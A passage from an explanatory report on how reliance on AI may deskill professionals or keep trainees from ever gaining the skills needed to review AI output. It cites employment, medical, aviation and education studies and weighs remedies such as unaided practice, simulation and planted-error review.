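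Canadian findings are weaker still. In their Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. They could not separate any effect of AI from the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions with the United States. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada does report that unemployed workers have had more difficulty finding jobs in highly exposed occupations, though the rate at which people leave or lose those jobs has stayed close to the rate in other occupations.

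Several of these studies point to a problem with hiring rather than dismissal, which matters because an occupation's future supervisors come from the people it hires. But none of the studies measures training. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that its data don't show first jobs, training or later careers. Hiring numbers alone don't show how well juniors are trained, since a firm might hire fewer and teach them better, or keep hiring them and teach them nothing.

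Employers may also give juniors harder work. In an experiment reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers read about entry-level tasks that were either standardised or required judgment. They were less willing to use AI instead of hiring another junior when the tasks required judgment, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Giving juniors such tasks would protect some entry-level jobs, but only for those who can already do them or whose employers will teach them.

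### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Medical educators distinguish two ways in which AI could leave a hospital without competent reviewers. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a doctor already had. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire it because AI did the reasoning during the doctor's training. A deskilled doctor may regain the skill with practice, but a never-skilled doctor has no earlier skill to regain and may not know what is missing. *AI In Dental Education* (Quinn, 2026) takes both terms from an article in *Nature Medicine*, along with a third, *mis-skilling*, in which a learner absorbs the AI's mistakes.

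The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, but in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

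A fall of six percentage points is large, and it appeared quickly in doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and something besides skill may have changed. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. When they used the tool, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. If reliance on AI were the whole explanation, doctors using AI should have found adenomas at least as often as they did before.

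Older research on pilots suggests which skills fade first. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with various amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The skills needed to review AI output are more like those mental skills than like flying by hand.

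Evidence of never-skilling comes mostly from short experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they had not used before. Developers who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which reviewers must do.

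The developers' quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task did poorly, while those who asked for explanations did about as well as people without AI. The developers chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable.

A larger trial avoided that problem by assigning students to different tools. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam where AI wasn't allowed. A second group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and was instructed to withhold the answer. They did even better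 in practice than the first group, and no worse in the exam than students who had practiced without AI.

These trials lasted an hour or a few lessons, and none followed a trainee into a profession. A trainee lawyer has years to make up for a poor first lesson, but if she uses AI the same way every day, the deficit could accumulate.

### What trainees learn by checking

If AI does the routine work, an employer could make checking it the entry-level job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches such a career for call centres, in which a worker moves from answering calls to handling difficult cases, then to judging quality, designing the AI's conversations and finally supervising operations. Over time, the worker would practise more on AI output and less on customers' calls. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such a career or hire fewer people.

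Research suggests that checking work can teach. Beginners in mathematics often learn more from studying a worked solution than from struggling with the same problem alone, probably because the struggle leaves them little attention for learning the method. Finding mistakes helps too. In *Using Erroneous Examples to Improve Mathematics Learning with a Web-Based Tutoring System* (2014), Adams, McLaren and colleagues report that pupils who found, explained and corrected errors in decimal problems did better on a later test than pupils who solved problems themselves.

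But teaching software told those pupils whether they were right, and a trainee who reviews real AI output often gets no such feedback. Suppose a trainee drafts 200 clauses a year and gets 40 of them wrong. A careful supervisor who reads every draft will give her up to 40 corrections. If she instead reviews 1,000 AI drafts, of which ten are wrong, and catches half the errors, she learns from five and never hears about the other five. As the AI improves, she sees fewer mistakes to learn from.

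A trainee who drafts a clause also has to make decisions that a reviewer can skip. She has to choose a notice period before she can write one, so she has a reason to look at the client's email. When the client later complains that the landlord rejected six months' notice, she knows which shortcut caused the problem, while someone who only approved the clause may remember nothing about it.

This experience is useful later. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Preserving the Bottom Rung*, an economist describes asking Anthropic's Claude to clean some data and getting results that looked wrong. The economist, who had made similar mistakes for decades, guessed that the AI had failed to trim stray spaces. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls learning this way "productive struggle" and argues that AI can short-circuit it. The anecdote does not show that people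 must make a mistake themselves to learn to recognize it, since a good teacher could have warned a beginner about stray spaces in a minute.

Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill at which a person can tell when AI is wrong. People below it compete with AI but cannot supervise it. A beginner hired as a reviewer would therefore do little useful checking at first, so her work could not cover the cost of her training.

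A beginner can still do some checks. A first-year lawyer can read every case cited in an AI draft and check whether it supports the argument. This would have caught most of the problems in the Kansas briefs, and she would learn some law while doing it. If a senior lawyer then goes over her conclusions, the review serves as her trainee work, and she learns from the corrections. But this takes up the senior lawyer's time, which firms often buy AI to save.

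A trainee therefore probably learns most from checking when she first writes down her own answer, then compares it with the AI's, and then finds out which was right. Only approving finished drafts leaves out the first and last steps, and automation bias makes the comparison less thorough.

### How schools and employers are trying to protect skill

One response is to make trainees prove that they can work unaided before they may use AI. Quinn recommends that dental schools use a three-stage programme taken from the *Nature Medicine* article. Students first learn to read X-rays, diagnose and plan treatment without AI, and examiners test them without it. Teachers then guide students in using AI. Finally, students work with it under clinical supervision. Quinn also recommends that students use AI to prepare diagnoses before class and spend the lesson criticising them.

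The plan fits the results with Turkish students, but the case for it is still mostly theoretical. Quinn cites a review of AI assistance in detecting tooth decay, which found some improvement in detection, inconsistent educational benefits and little evidence of lasting learning. An examination without AI can at least reveal gaps in skill that good assisted work would hide, but it cannot show that the programme as a whole produces better dentists or that graduates will keep the skill.

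The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* recommends that people who already have the skill regularly practice without the system, as pilots fly without the autopilot. It asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to notice a missing clause. Practice is a sensible precaution, though there is little direct evidence of how much people need. The study of pilots suggests that what people practice matters too, because flying by hand for ten minutes does not exercise the ability to navigate without a map display.

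A hospital could have radiologists read scans without AI on randomly chosen days, then compare their findings with the tool's. This would both maintain and measure their skill. It could also harm patients if the tool is clearly better, so it would be safer to run the tool afterwards as a second reader, or to use old scans.

Simulated cases avoid that risk. Cook, Hatala and colleagues (2011), in *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, pooled 609 studies and found that simulation greatly improved learners' knowledge and skills compared with no training, with moderate benefits for patients. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most of the other remedies, but it predates generative AI and does not show that simulation can replace real work. Simulation can give a trainee a hundred rare emergencies in a month, but it is less good at teaching her what to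 do when a patient leaves out important details.

Planted errors can serve the same purpose in ordinary work, as long as the reviewer immediately learns what she missed. A firm that already plants errors to measure its reviewers would only need to add an explanation.

AI can also teach. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than in an active-learning class. The tutor made them complete the reasoning themselves. The researchers tested the students immediately after the lessons, so the benefit may not have lasted. The result still makes it hard to argue that trainees should avoid AI altogether, since a supervisor with forty contracts to check may have no time to teach.

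None of these methods pays for itself. Under one proposal that Kellogg Insight reports, trainees would repay the employer by working for lower wages for an extended period afterward. Like the old indenture, this has the disadvantage of tying a young person to one employer. Governments could also contribute. According to Garicano, Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training in judgment, and groups of competing firms could share the cost of training people whom any of them might hire. A subsidy should depend on what trainees can do unaided at the end, or firms may collect it for teaching them to approve AI output without judging it.

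### Whether future reviewers need the same skills

All of these remedies assume that future reviewers will need the same skills as current ones. Few people now learn to use a library's card catalogue, with little harm. If AI drafts every lease, a lawyer may never need to draft one quickly from memory, and she could spend those months of training learning what clients want or how AI systems fail.

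Quinn allows for this with the term *differently skilled*, for people whose strength lies in using AI selectively and judging its output in context. But Quinn insists that they must already have sound basic knowledge and be able to reason independently. Rayo similarly expects general principles from several disciplines to help people direct AI and judge its work better. Both views are compatible with dropping much routine practice, but neither supports dropping the basics.

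Existing experiments give some support to keeping the older skills. The most experienced radiologists, who had learned to read mammograms without AI, were the best at resisting wrong suggestions about mammograms. They may also have had more confidence or better general judgment, so the comparison does not prove that unaided practice was the reason.

Skill at doing the work without AI helps a reviewer less where AI is far ahead, as Microsoft's diagnostic system is on very hard cases. A generalist who reviews such a system mostly needs to check that it has the facts about the patient right and to know where it tends to fail. Medical schools have long taught the first skill as part of ordinary care, but not the second.

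Schools and employers could settle some of this by experiment. Before a law school stops teaching students to draft leases by hand, it could train one group to draft and another, for the same number of hours, to review, then give both groups the same AI drafts with planted errors. If the students trained to review catch as many errors, including kinds they have not practised on, the school can probably drop the drafting.
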